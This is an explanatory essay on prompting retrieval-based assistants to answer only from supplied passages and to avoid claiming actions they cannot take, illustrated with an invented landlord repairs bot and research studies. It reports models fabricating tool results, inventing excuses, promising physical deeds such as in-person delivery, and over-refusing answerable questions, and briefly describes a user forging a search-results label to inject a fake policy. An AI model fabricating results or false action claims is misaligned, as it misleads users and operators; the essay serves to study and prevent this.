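# Prompting language models to answer from retrieved sources and not to claim real-world actions

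## What these prompts ask of a model, and why it needs asking

A conversational language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes replies using what it learned in training and its prompt, which is all the text it receives before replying. Many organisations that offer such a model to the public want its facts to come only from the prompt. A landlord or a tax office, for example, wants the model to answer from the organisation's own documents and to say when they do not cover a question. It also does not want the model to tell people that help is on its way when nobody has sent any. The easiest way to get this behaviour is to ask for it in the prompt.

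In an invented example, a landlord with a few hundred flats sets up a repairs assistant that can search the landlord's repairs handbook but cannot book anything, telephone anyone or send anyone out. Three tenants message it one morning. The first has no hot water and asks how soon the landlord will fix the boiler. The handbook gives a limit of 24 hours. The second ran an electric heater while the boiler was off and asks whether the landlord will refund the electricity. The handbook has nothing on refunds. The third has a leaking kitchen tap and wants a plumber tomorrow morning.

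The landlord wants the assistant to tell the first tenant "within 24 hours" and to tell the second that the handbook does not contain the answer, which is called an abstention. The assistant should tell the third tenant that it cannot send a plumber, and how to reach someone who can. Without instructions, a model might well give the first tenant a time limit typical of landlords, tell the second to keep the receipts, and assure the third that a plumber will be there at nine. That last reply is a false action claim, a statement by the model that it did, is doing or will do something that it did not do or cannot do.

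### Continuing a text

A language model computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, and the result is called a base model. Given a question, a base model continues the text, which may not give an answer. When Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) gave DeepMind's base model Gopher the question "What am I thinking?" in *Scaling Language Models*, it produced a diary entry about waking from a dream in one attempt, a note about films to see after the Golden Globes in another, and a string of further questions in a third. Each could plausibly follow that sentence on a web page.

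To get an answer from a base model, one writes the beginning of a document in which an answer would come next. A transcript works well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the traditional method, which is to format the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, put sample conversations before it (one group in 2021 used fourteen), and let the model write the assistant's next turn. The samples are called few-shot examples, and they largely determine how a base model responds.

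Today's chat models have gone through a second phase of training, called post-training, in which developers adjust the model on dialogues to make the replies they prefer more likely. The model can then answer questions and follow instructions without first being shown examples. The operator steers it mainly through the system prompt, the text placed before the user's messages. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a 2025 trial in which Claude ran a small office shop, the system prompt began by stating that the model owned the business. Examples are still useful because a chat model is still completing the assistant's turn in a transcript.

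Retrieval adds a step before the reply. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, takes the tenant's question, searches the handbook and places the best-matching pieces, called retrieved passages, in the prompt. The model does not change, but it has more text to continue from. With the boiler rule a few lines above its reply, it is very likely to write "24 hours".

But what the model learned in training still shapes every word it writes, because without that knowledge it could not understand an English sentence in the handbook. An operator therefore cannot switch the knowledge off and can only ask the model not to take facts from it. The finished reply also doesn't show where a given fact came from, even when it includes a citation, since the model may have produced the answer from memory and added a plausible source. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a study of how models produce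 citations, treats as unverified the common assumption that a cited document influenced the sentence that cites it.

### Grounded and true are different properties

A claim is grounded, or supported, when the retrieved passages confirm it. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) applies a strict version of this test using a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's answers. The document must state or directly imply every fact in a sentence, so a sentence fails if it adds even one unsupported detail, however plausible.

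None of this settles whether the claim is true. The repairs assistant could write a sentence of any of four sorts:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | "The landlord fixes a boiler with no hot water within 24 hours." The handbook has this limit and the landlord keeps to it. | "The repairs line is open on Saturdays." The handbook has these hours, but the landlord cut them last spring. |
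| **Ungrounded** | "Low water pressure can make a boiler cut out." This is so, but no passage mentions pressure. | "Send in your receipts and the landlord will refund the electricity." No passage mentions refunds, and the landlord does not pay them. |

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes both mixed cases, though it counts an answer that misinterprets its source as grounded but incorrect. The stricter test would count that answer as ungrounded.

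An instruction to answer only from the sources affects whether a claim is grounded (the rows of this table), but not whether it is true (the columns). It removes the remark about water pressure, which might have helped the tenant, and lets the old opening hours through. The case for accepting this trade-off is that somebody can check groundedness by comparing the reply with the passage, whereas checking truth may take a gas engineer. The landlord can also correct an error in the handbook in one place. The argument is stronger where the user has nothing to check the reply against. *REMORA* (2026), which presents an assistant that helps people remember their own conversations, observes that users cannot look up what somebody said in the kitchen, and that their memory is what the system is meant to make up for.

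How often a grounded answer is also correct depends on the system. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) compared programs that answer questions about long records of past conversations. QEMem's answers were fully grounded 77.7% of the time, and both grounded and correct 73.2% of the time. For SimpleMem, the figures were 82.3% and 73.6%. So about one in twenty of QEMem's answers and one in twelve of SimpleMem's were faithful to the record but still marked wrong. Some of these were incomplete rather than false, because a correct answer had to include every item the question asked for.

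### Why a model does neither by default

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong, so the condition in the prompt was evidently not enough to stop it from guessing.

Their explanation begins with the first phase of training. Suppose someone used a language model for an easier job, sorting valid statements from errors, by accepting every statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the two kinds of mistake are tied together, roughly as

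(rate of errors in writing) ≳ 2 × (rate of errors in sorting).

The bound holds when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated, as they tend to be after the first phase. Sorting is unreliable for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A landlord's refund policy is also a fact of this kind, and most such policies have probably never appeared in any training text.

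Post-training could in principle teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate replies also often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and training on their ratings passes this preference on to the model.

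Kalai and colleagues note that search reduces such errors, but the scoring still favours a guess whenever the search finds no clear answer, as with the tenant who wants a refund. Models still make things up. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) gave models tool results that contained no usable value, and 14.1% of replies either asserted a value anyway or declined with an invented excuse.

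*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, which outputs "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. The two results seem compatible, because the proof requires the right answer to every question, while the program is allowed to leave questions unanswered. A prompt that permits abstention gives a model the same option.

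The plumber case is somewhat different because the model lacks the ability to send one, and its promise more likely comes from the human writing it learned from. Marks and colleagues argue that a chat model in effect simulates a character, the Assistant, built out of characters in its training text, many of whom are people. People can make phone calls and do physical work. In writing, someone at a repairs desk who hears about a leaking tap tends to answer that a plumber is coming, so a promise is the natural continuation.

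Marks and colleagues point to OpenAI's model o3, which sometimes described running code on its own MacBook. The Claude model in the office shop told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. The Decoder reported that it had earlier claimed to have signed contracts in person at the Simpsons' home address. These anecdotes don't show how often models make such claims. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is, but it explains why a model would claim to have a body when no developer had any reason to make it do so.

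### History: DeepMind's prompts of 2021 and 2022

The Gopher dialogue prompt of 2021 is an early published attempt to turn a base model into an assistant with only a prompt. Rae and colleagues wrote in a short introduction that Gopher "always tells the truth", then added thirteen sample exchanges. The full prompt took up about 800 of the 2,048 tokens (word pieces) that the model could handle at once. It worked surprisingly well for conversation. In 1,400 ratings, people showed no preference for a version of Gopher further trained on dialogue over the version that had only the prompt.

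The prompt did not guarantee true answers. When a user asked who had won the women's US Open in 2021, the prompted Gopher model named Naomi Osaka, but the winner was Emma Raducanu. The model replied "No" when the user asked whether it had any uncertainty about its answers, even though its training text ended in November 2020 and could not have included the result.

Another transcript shows both failures in one exchange. A user asked about the history of Prague Castle. Although the model had no search tool, it replied that it was not sure it had learned this, offered to look it up, and, after the user agreed, gave a founding date and the names of two kings. None of the thirteen samples shows Gopher looking anything up, so the model did not copy the offer from them. But in the last sample Gopher boasts that it "can do pretty much anything", which probably encouraged the offer.

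A few months later another DeepMind group gave Gopher real search results. The prompt in *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering* (Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2022) contained fifteen examples, each with a piece of evidence, a question and an answer, followed by a paragraph found through Google and a new question. Scores fell on every dataset when the question came before the evidence.

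On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, Gopher matched the reference answer 25.8% of the time without retrieved text, 32.7% with paragraphs from Google search results, and 38.4% with a better method of choosing among candidate answers. Poor search explains only part of the remaining gap, since the right answer was in the top fifty paragraphs for 85% of the questions. Even with the correct passage supplied, Gopher scored 61.7%, though exact matching also marks some good answers wrong because of their wording.

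Lazaridou and colleagues also tested Gopher on 80 questions about events from 2021 onwards, after its training text ended. Search raised the score from 15.8% to 22.4%, but with search the model had scored 28.1% on the full question set. They suspected that the model's outdated knowledge was interfering with its use of the new evidence. Eighty questions are too few to prove this, but the lower score is what one would expect if a model cannot disregard what it learned in training.

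Sparrow combined the two lines of work later in 2022. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) started from Chinchilla, a newer DeepMind model, wrote a dialogue prompt modelled on Gopher's, and added turns for search queries and search results. They revised the prompt as testing exposed faults, and published it in full. They also wrote 23 rules for the agent, some of which covered claims to have a body or to take actions in the world, because raters might otherwise let such statements pass.

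DeepMind asked raters whether each factual answer was plausible and whether the evidence supported it. It did not ask whether the answer was true because, as *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) explains, that is hard to verify even for experts. The model frequently broke the rules on correctness when it was given only the prompt, without further training.

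## Keeping retrieved text apart from what the model writes

An instruction to answer from the retrieved passages is only useful if the passages really came from a search. A language model can write a convincing passage as easily as it can write an answer. If the repairs assistant made up an extract from the handbook and then answered from it, anyone checking the reply against the extract would find nothing wrong. So the first design choice is to let the model write the search query and the reply, while the harness has to supply the passages.

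### Sparrow's procedure

Sparrow is a good specimen because its whole conversation was one plain text, laid out like the script of a play. The turns that Glaese and colleagues added for searching carry the labels "Search Query" and "Search Results", and a turn with evidence has four steps:

1. The program adds the user's message to the script.
2. The program adds the label "Search Query", and the model continues the text by writing a query.
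3. The program sends the query to Google and writes a page title and a fragment of the page under the label "Search Results".
4. The program adds the label "Sparrow", and the model continues by writing the reply.

The model therefore runs twice, and the program searches in between. The query has to make sense on its own, because Google receives nothing else. In one example from the prompt, the user has been asking about Big Ben and then asks who designed the tower, so the query is "big ben tower architect".

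In a script, one speech ends where the next begins, so the model marked the end of its turn by writing two line breaks, a speaker's name and a colon. The program cut the text there, whichever speaker the model had named. Chinchilla, the model underneath Sparrow, usually got this format right from the prompt alone, and in later training Glaese and colleagues penalised turns that broke it.

The prompt, the conversation and the search results all had to fit into 2,048 tokens, so the program kept at most 500 characters of each page, roughly 80 words. It searched the page for the snippet that Google displays under a result, then kept up to 100 characters before the matching words and the rest of the 500 after. If it could not match the snippet to the page well enough, it used the snippet alone. An excerpt this short can easily omit something important. For example, if the handbook gives 24 hours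 for a boiler and the next paragraph makes an exception for bank holidays, the excerpt may include only the 24-hour figure.

Long conversations cause a similar loss. *A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona* (2023) describes an assistant built on the same kind of script. The script grows with every turn until the program has to drop the earliest turns. In a system with retrieval, the dropped text could include the source passage for an answer the user is still asking about.

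Not every message needs a search, and Sparrow had a neat way of deciding. The program took the conversation up to the end of the user's message and calculated how likely the model was to continue with each of two labels. It searched if

log P("Search Query" | conversation) > log P("Sparrow" | conversation).

Sparrow searched or replied directly, depending on which label was more likely. To make this comparison more accurate, Glaese and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for it, with examples in which factual questions led to a search and small talk led straight to a reply. Another version of Sparrow drafted four replies without evidence and four with it, and models trained on raters' judgements then picked the best of the eight.

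For the repairs assistant, a missed search is worse than a needless one, because it leaves the model to answer from its own knowledge, while a search after "good morning" wastes only a moment. That is a reason to search every time, at least for anything that resembles a question. Current interfaces allow this, and the worked example in Anthropic's *Search results*, a guide for developers, forces the model to call the search tool before it answers.

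### If nothing stops the model after the query

The procedure depends on stopping the model at the end of step 2. Search results follow the query in every example in the prompt, so a model that keeps going will tend to write the results label and then some results.

The usual remedy is a stop sequence, a string of characters that the operator chooses in advance. When the model produces that string, generation ends and the harness takes over. For the repairs assistant, the label that introduces search results would do. Here is the boiler question from the first tenant, with and without it:

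| | With a stop sequence | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Tenant's message** | "I've got no hot water. How soon will you fix the boiler?" | "I've got no hot water. How soon will you fix the boiler?" |
| **Query, from the model** | "boiler repair time limit no hot water" | "boiler repair time limit no hot water" |
| **Search results** | The harness inserts: "Loss of hot water: the landlord repairs the boiler within 24 hours." | The model writes: "Heating repairs: the landlord aims to repair boilers within three working days." |
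| **Reply, from the model** | "The landlord will fix it within 24 hours." | "The landlord will fix it within three working days." |
| **What happens next** | The harness waits for the tenant. | The model may write the tenant's next message too. |

The transcript on the right looks as credible as the one on the left. The model filled the gap with typical text, so the passage reads like something a landlord's handbook might contain. A grounding rule in the prompt would not help, because the reply does follow the passage above it.

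Stopping the model at a label can leave that label out of the output. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had to correct a notebook in its course on building agents because this happened with the label "Observation". The harness has to put the label back before adding the tool's result, or the result runs on directly from the model's words.

Plain-text labels are also easy to forge. A tenant could type a line that begins with the results label, followed by a generous refund policy. Unless the harness removes or alters such lines, the model cannot reliably tell from the text that the tenant wrote the policy.

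### How often models report results they never received

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined what happens when a harness leaves this gap open. The study covered 13 agents (models connected to tools) and re-scored 33,583 traces, each recording one attempt at a task. The tools were simulated calendars, weather services, medical records and shops. Because their outputs were predictable, Gurram could work out what a correct call would have returned and compare it with the agent's answer.

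The harness prompted each model to write an action in a set format, such as a request for the weather in Mumbai, and later a final answer. It had no stop sequence, so a model could keep writing after the action. The parser, which read the model's output, checked for a final answer first. If a model wrote an action and a final answer in the same output, the harness accepted the answer and never ran the action.

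Gurram counted a trace as fabricated if no tool had returned anything but the answer still claimed a result or a completed action. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These are probably underestimates, because the detection rule was rarely wrong when it flagged a trace but missed about a third of the cases that a judge model flagged. Gurram had no human labels to check which was right when the two disagreed.

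In the logs for the nine proprietary models, 469 traces from this part of the study contained no executed call, and in 462 of them the model had written an action and a final answer together. Many of these models had therefore asked for the tool, but the harness discarded the request. By the judge model's count, GPT-4.1-mini made up a result in 28 of its 30 traces without a call, while GPT-4o-mini did so in only 29 of 120. GPT-4o-mini's other answers in those traces included placeholders and statements of what it was about to do.

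Changing the interface raised Qwen2.5-14B's rate of tool calling from 61% of traces in this harness to 93.5% with native function calling, in which the model writes its request in a dedicated format that it learned in training. The comparison didn't measure fabrication, so it doesn't prove that native calling would have removed the invented results. But models that called tools less often tended to fabricate more, and a model that has received a real result should be less likely to invent one. Gurram also suggests adding a stop sequence after the action, or rejecting any final answer that follows an action the harness has not run.

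The simulated tools do not seem to be the cause. In a smaller trial with different tasks, four OpenAI models gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

An operator who reads only the replies could easily miss that a model ran no tool. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran none in 94% of the ordinary tasks that Gurram could verify. A crude check that looked for words from a reference text still passed 63.4% of the model's answers, because they named the right city or event. Gurram's check, which also examined the tool calls, passed 5.6%.

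The newest of the 13 models came out in 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to how today's models behave. Gurram also warns that they describe the models only as run in this particular harness. The parser's fault still matters, because it would discard a request from any model that wrote its answer too early.

In *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a developer on the LangChain forum reported a related fault with a somewhat newer model. The agent worked well on questions that needed a couple of tool calls, but on questions that needed five or more, the model sometimes wrote a call that the harness did not recognise. The harness then treated the raw call as the final answer and ended the run. This is one developer's report, but it shows that a dedicated format also depends on a harness that reads it correctly.

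A second experiment in Gurram's study shows a limit of this separation. After a model had written its first call, the harness secretly changed one detail, for example from London to Manchester, and then ran the call. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, this raised the share of wrong outcomes from 52.4% to 74.5%. Where the altered call ran without errors, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for a model to notice the change and repeat the call correctly. So a genuine search result can still be the wrong one. If the repairs assistant searches for "boiler service" when the tenant needs "boiler breakdown", the harness will insert a real passage about annual servicing.

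### Separate messages in current interfaces

Providers have since started using the interface, rather than the prompt's wording, to separate retrieved text from what the model writes. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* describes a format in which developers defined tools inside the prompt. Anthropic marked that format as out of date and recommended a structured one as more reliable.

In the structured version, the developer sends a list of tools along with the conversation. The model can respond with a tool call, which has a name and arguments in fixed fields. In OpenAI's *Function calling*, the application sends the tools, receives a call, runs the code, sends a second request with the output, and receives either a reply or another call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same limited role for the model, which "never runs anything on its own". If the model writes that it will book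 a plumber but has no booking tool, the application has nothing to run and no plumber is booked.

The stop is now part of the response format. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that the response includes a code showing that the model stopped to use a tool, and that each call has an identifier. The harness returns the result in a separate block with the same identifier. OpenAI's interface pairs calls and outputs in the same way. A harness can therefore check that every result belongs to a call it ran, without searching prose for labels. If developers are writing text-matching code to extract a decision from the model's output, Anthropic advises them to make that decision a tool call instead.

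Anthropic also enforces some of the boundary. Its interface rejects search results that a developer places in the assistant's messages. Its models since Claude 4.6 no longer accept a prefilled reply, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*. The developer begins a prefilled reply and the model continues it, much as Sparrow's program wrote a label for the model to continue from. Developers who used prefilled replies to add background information now have to put it in the user's message or supply it through a tool.

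Even with this structure, a model can invent a handbook rule in its reply. But the structure keeps a reliable record of what the search returned, so a person or a program can check the reply against it.

### Laying out the passages and the question

Once the harness controls the evidence, it can also label that evidence. Anthropic's format for search results requires a title and a source for each result, and the source can be a web address or an internal reference. Glama's *search tool*, a specification for developers, has much the same fields: an identifier, a title and an address for citation. For the boiler rule, the harness might supply "Repairs handbook, section 4.2" as the source and "Loss of heating and hot water" as the title. Anthropic's *Define tools* recommends using stable, meaningful identifiers and leaving out fields the model doesn't need, since clutter makes the important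 part harder to find.

The harness should put each rule in the handbook in its own block, so that the tenant can see exactly which rule an answer relies on. Claude cites whole blocks of text, so if one block held the entire chapter on heating, a citation would point to the entire chapter.

Dates are worth including too, because the old Saturday opening hours look current unless something near them shows when the landlord last revised the page. The revision date could go in Anthropic's optional field for background about a document, which the model can use but will not cite. The model also needs today's date to compare with the revision date. Sparrow's program wrote the current date into the prompt each time, so the model didn't have to guess it from its training.

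An empty search result also needs a label. Anthropic recommends returning a short text such as "No results found" so that the model can explain the outcome. If the search tool fails, the harness can return the error message and flag it as an error. The assistant should tell the second tenant whether it found nothing about refunds in the handbook or could not search the handbook just now.

For prompts with more than about 20,000 tokens of documents, Anthropic recommends putting the documents near the top and the user's question after them. An earlier version of its guide reported a benefit of up to 30% in tests. Willison (2024) quoted that figure in *Long context prompting tips* in August 2024, so it comes from models that are now more than two years old. The current guide gives the same advice without the figure. Gopher also did better with the evidence first, though its passages were only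 a paragraph long.

In a conversation with a search tool, the question naturally comes before the search results, because the tenant has to ask before the harness can search. This order probably matters little when the retrieved passage is only a few sentences. With long documents, the harness can run the search before it calls the model and put the results above the question in the same message, or it can repeat the question below the results, which Anthropic's format permits.

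Instructions can also come after the evidence. In OpenAI's example, the first request lets the model call a tool that returns a horoscope. The second request carries the tool's output and adds the instruction to respond only with a horoscope from the tool. The sample code in Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* likewise adds the rule "Answer only with the tool output" to the follow-up request.

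## Writing the instruction to answer only from the sources

After the harness puts real passages in the prompt, the operator still has to tell the model how to use them. Glaese and colleagues did this in one sentence, which described Sparrow as "providing only information supported by the results". That clearly rules out invented facts but leaves many ordinary cases undecided.

Some replies in the same prompt's sample exchanges go beyond the sources. When the user asks why the Nobel Prize is prestigious, the reply quotes a BBC News article and adds that the prize is "really hard to get", which is not in the excerpt. The search result for London's weather reads "Cloudy. 16° 60°", and the reply gives a maximum of 16 degrees Celsius, although neither "maximum" nor "Celsius" appears in the result. When the user asks what colour the sky is, the reply is "Blue", without a search. Most people would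 accept the last two replies, but the instruction, read strictly, forbids both. The operator has to decide how much common knowledge and inference to allow, and what the model should do when the passages answer only part of a question, don't answer it at all or contradict each other.

### Which statements need a source

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers to state in the prompt which statements need evidence, how much they need and what the model should do if it finds none. A greeting such as "Good morning" needs no evidence. When Sparrow replied without searching, it used a different prompt without the grounding sentence, so the rule never applied to small talk. A system prompt normally stays in place for the whole conversation, so the repairs assistant's rule has to include an exception for small talk. Otherwise, a model that takes the rule literally might respond to a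 tenant's greeting by saying that the handbook does not cover it. Literal reading has become more likely with at least one model, as OpenAI trained GPT-4.1, released in 2025, to follow instructions more literally than its predecessors, according to *Using GPT-4.1*.

The instruction is harder to write when answers also need common knowledge. *How to Master GPT-4.1 Prompts* quotes two wordings from OpenAI's guidance. Under the strict wording, the model may use only the documents in the prompt and must reply that it doesn't have the information if they don't contain the answer. The mixed wording has the model use the documents by default, but it can add "some of your own knowledge" where the answer needs other basic knowledge.

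The mixed wording would help a tenant with a burst pipe. If the handbook tells tenants to turn off the stopcock without explaining what that is, a strictly grounded assistant can't explain it either. But "basic" has no clear limit. A model trained on hundreds of tenancy guides could treat a typical repair deadline as basic knowledge, which is what the landlord set up the search to prevent. It seems better to let the assistant explain everyday words but require a passage to support any statement about repairs, time limits, charges or the landlord's rules.

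Emergencies need separate treatment. If a tenant smells gas and the search returns nothing useful, the assistant must not reply that the handbook lacks the answer, and it shouldn't improvise safety advice either. The landlord can write emergency instructions into the system prompt and tell the model to give them before it does anything else, so that the advice still comes from text the landlord has approved.

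### Inference and arithmetic

Google's *Prompt design strategies* includes a short grounding rule, "Respond with only the text provided", in an example about a broken internet router. The user describes a slowly blinking yellow light, the prompt includes the router's troubleshooting guide, and the reply copies the guide's entry for that light verbatim. This works when the guide has an entry for the user's exact question.

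Tenants often ask questions that the handbook doesn't answer directly. Suppose a tenant reported a boiler failure at six on Monday evening and asks at noon on Wednesday whether the landlord is late. The handbook gives a limit of 24 hours but not this tenant's deadline, so the assistant has to add 24 hours to the time of the report and compare the result with the current time.

Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may apply a broad ban such as "do not infer" too widely and fail at basic logic, arithmetic or combining information from different parts of a document. Google recommends telling the model to "perform calculations and logical deductions based strictly on the provided text" and not to bring in outside information. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models decline to answer from flawed passages, uses a prompt that similarly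 permits common-sense inference and basic mathematics if the model works only on information in the passages.

But Google's guide also contains a much stricter instruction, which includes the ban the guide warns about. It is meant for prompts that contradict real-world facts, such as a story in which crabs have never existed. The model must not "assume or infer from the provided facts", and must treat anything the provided text does not mention as "completely untruthful".

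If a landlord copied that text, the assistant might refuse to work out whether the boiler repair is late. It might also tell the second tenant that the landlord does not refund electricity, because the handbook never mentions refunds. OpenAI cautions that a lack of evidence should not automatically become a factual "no". Here the "no" would happen to be true, but by the same reasoning the assistant would tell tenants that the landlord does not offer something when the offer is described in another document.

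A model that is allowed to infer may stretch a rule. For example, it might apply the 24-hour limit for a boiler with no hot water to a tenant who reports lukewarm water. The instruction can allow the model to apply rules to the tenant's case, and tell it to give the rule and explain the doubt when it isn't clear whether the rule applies.

### A refusal code or a marked guess

If the passages don't contain the answer, the model can decline, or it can guess and label the guess. Muhamed and colleagues have it decline. Their prompt tells the model to answer if and only if it can derive a complete and faithful answer solely from the passages. Otherwise it must return one of seven refusal codes and nothing else. The codes cover missing information, an ambiguous question, contradictory passages, a question with a false assumption, information at the wrong level of detail, a request for an opinion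 or prediction, and any other problem.

Several codes can fit the same question, so the prompt also ranks them, with a false assumption first and missing information last. The model should therefore report information as missing only if no more specific code applies.

*Retriever Portfolios* (Stouras, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026), a paper on choosing among search methods for each question, uses an answering prompt that allows guesses. If the retrieved passages support an answer, the model should give it in a few words, mark it "evidence" and list the numbers of the passages it used. If they don't, the model should answer from its own knowledge and mark the answer "guess".

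| | Muhamed and colleagues | Stouras and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **The passages support an answer** | The model gives the answer. | The model gives a short answer, marked as evidence, with passage numbers. |
| **The passages lack the answer** | The model returns the code for missing information. | The model gives its best guess, marked as a guess. |
| **The passages disagree** | The model returns the code for contradiction. | The model picks the answer with the strongest explicit support. |
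| **"Will the landlord refund my electricity?"** | The code for missing information | Perhaps "No", marked as a guess |

Refusal codes suit a system in which a program reads the output. The harness could respond to the code for ambiguity by asking the tenant a question, and to the code for contradiction by alerting whoever maintains the handbook. A tenant should never see the code, so the harness would have to replace it with a sentence.

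However, models do confuse the codes. When the passage had information at the wrong level of detail, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right code only 25% of the time in the single-passage test, and in half of these cases it reported the information as missing. So an operator should probably define separate codes only where the harness will treat them differently. Strictness can also lose useful answers. In the same test, GPT-4o refused 62.8% of the questions it should have answered.

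The marked guess makes sense for Stouras and colleagues' work because they scored short answers by exact match with a reference, so a guess could earn a point, unlike an abstention. Their system could also run several searches for one question and get an answer from each. Another prompt then told a model to choose the most trustworthy answer and to prefer those marked as evidence, so it mainly chose a guess when no search had produced anything better.

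Their experiments compared search methods using the same answering prompt throughout, so they don't show how accurate the labels were. The model applies the label itself and could mark an answer from memory as evidence. A harness can reject an evidence answer that lists no passages, but a passage number alone doesn't show whether the passage supports the answer.

Outside benchmarks, a labelled guess is most useful to someone who wants a lead and can check it. The landlord's own plumbers might welcome "not in the manual, but probably the pressure sensor". A tenant who reads "probably refundable" may run an electric heater for a week because of it, and will reasonably think the landlord said so. The repairs assistant should therefore follow the strict design, but reply with a plain sentence instead of a code.

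Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* recommends giving the model explicit permission to say it doesn't know. Anthropic says this can "drastically reduce false information" but gives no figures. Permission isn't always enough, as DeepSeek-V3's invented birthdays showed. Without it, though, a model that doesn't know the answer must either break an instruction to answer or make something up.

It helps to specify the exact words the assistant should use when it can't find an answer. If it always writes "I couldn't find that in the repairs handbook", tenants learn what the sentence means and the landlord can count how often it appears. The sentence is also more accurate than "the handbook doesn't cover that", because the search may have missed the right page. OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.5 lists an unanswered core question as a good reason for a second search, so the assistant should search once more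 with different words before it says it couldn't find the answer.

### Partial answers, false assumptions and disagreements

A prompt that demands a complete answer works badly for questions that the sources only partly answer. If a tenant asks in one message when the landlord will fix the boiler and whether the landlord will refund the electricity, the RefusalBench prompt makes the model return a refusal code, and the tenant doesn't learn about the 24-hour repair time. A person is better off getting the half that the handbook supports, with a clear statement of what is missing. The model has to name the missing part, or the tenant may take a confident answer about the boiler as an answer to both questions.

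Some questions contain a mistaken assumption. In Sparrow's prompt, a user asks what year Big Ben was transported from Paris, and the reply corrects the user and describes where the bell is. The passage never mentions Paris, so the correction depends on a small inference from the bell's location in London. If a tenant writes "since you have three days to fix my boiler", the assistant should likewise correct the figure before answering the rest.

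Published advice differs on what the model should do when passages disagree. Stouras and colleagues tell it to favour the answer supported by more passages and clearer wording. OpenAI's *Citation formatting* recommends citing the conflicting sources and describing the disagreement accurately. Counting passages may work for encyclopedia articles written by different people, but it is unsafe for a handbook. If the landlord has corrected the Saturday opening hours on one page but four others still have the old ones, a model that counts passages will favour the wrong hours.

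Revision dates are better evidence but imperfect, because the landlord may have revised a page last month without checking the opening hours on it. The assistant should give both versions with their dates and refer the tenant to the repairs office. This is a little annoying for the tenant, but it also alerts someone who can correct the error.

### Showing where the answer came from

The simplest form of attribution names the source in the sentence, as Sparrow's sample reply does with "According to the BBC News article". This adds a few words, but the tenant can see at once that a rule comes from the handbook and can ask to see it. However, "according to the handbook" doesn't show the tenant or a program where in the handbook to look.

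A more demanding instruction is to have the model quote the sources before answering. For documents of more than about 20,000 tokens, Anthropic recommends that Claude first extract the relevant passages word for word and then work only from those quotations. If it finds none, it should say so. This probably helps because a model continues the text it is given, and the answer now follows a short, relevant quotation instead of a hundred pages. The harness can also check exact quotations by searching for them in the document.

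Anthropic also suggests the reverse order, in which the model drafts its text, looks for a quotation to support each claim, and removes any claim without one. This suits a press release or a report better than a chat, where the tenant is waiting for a reply.

Few studies have measured the effect. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, combined several of these devices in one prompt. They told Gemini 1.5 Pro to give its reasoning with quotations or paraphrases, then the number of the source page, and finally the answer or the words "Answer not found in the given context". The model still gave a false answer 54.3% of the time when the pages did not contain the right one. They did not test the same prompt without the quoting step, so the step may have helped, but it was far from enough for that model. They also allowed paraphrases, which a program can't check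 by exact matching.

The repairs assistant retrieves passages only a few sentences long, so a separate quoting step would mostly make it write everything twice. But it should copy time limits and charges exactly, because a friendly paraphrase can easily turn "24 hours" into "the next day".

Each passage gets a stable citation identifier, which the model writes after any sentence the passage supports. The harness then turns the identifier into a link or a highlighted extract. OpenAI recommends one identifier per block of text for most systems, because identifiers for individual lines are harder for the model to get right. It also recommends a citation format close to the ones its models saw in training, because an unfamiliar format leads to more errors, especially when the model does little reasoning before it replies.

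The prompt should forbid invented labels and citations of outside knowledge. The harness can enforce the ban on invented labels by comparing each label in the answer with the list that the search returned. This check doesn't catch a real label placed after a sentence that the cited passage doesn't support.

The landlord can use the section number for both purposes. A tenant can understand "Under section 4.2 of the handbook", and a program can check whether the search returned section 4.2. A section number is less precise than a hidden marker, but it works if someone prints the reply or reads it out over the phone.

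### Emphasis and order

OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.5 advises keeping words like "always" and "never" for rules that have no exceptions, and using decision rules for matters of judgement, such as when to search again. The ban on unsupported time limits has no exceptions, so "must" is appropriate there.

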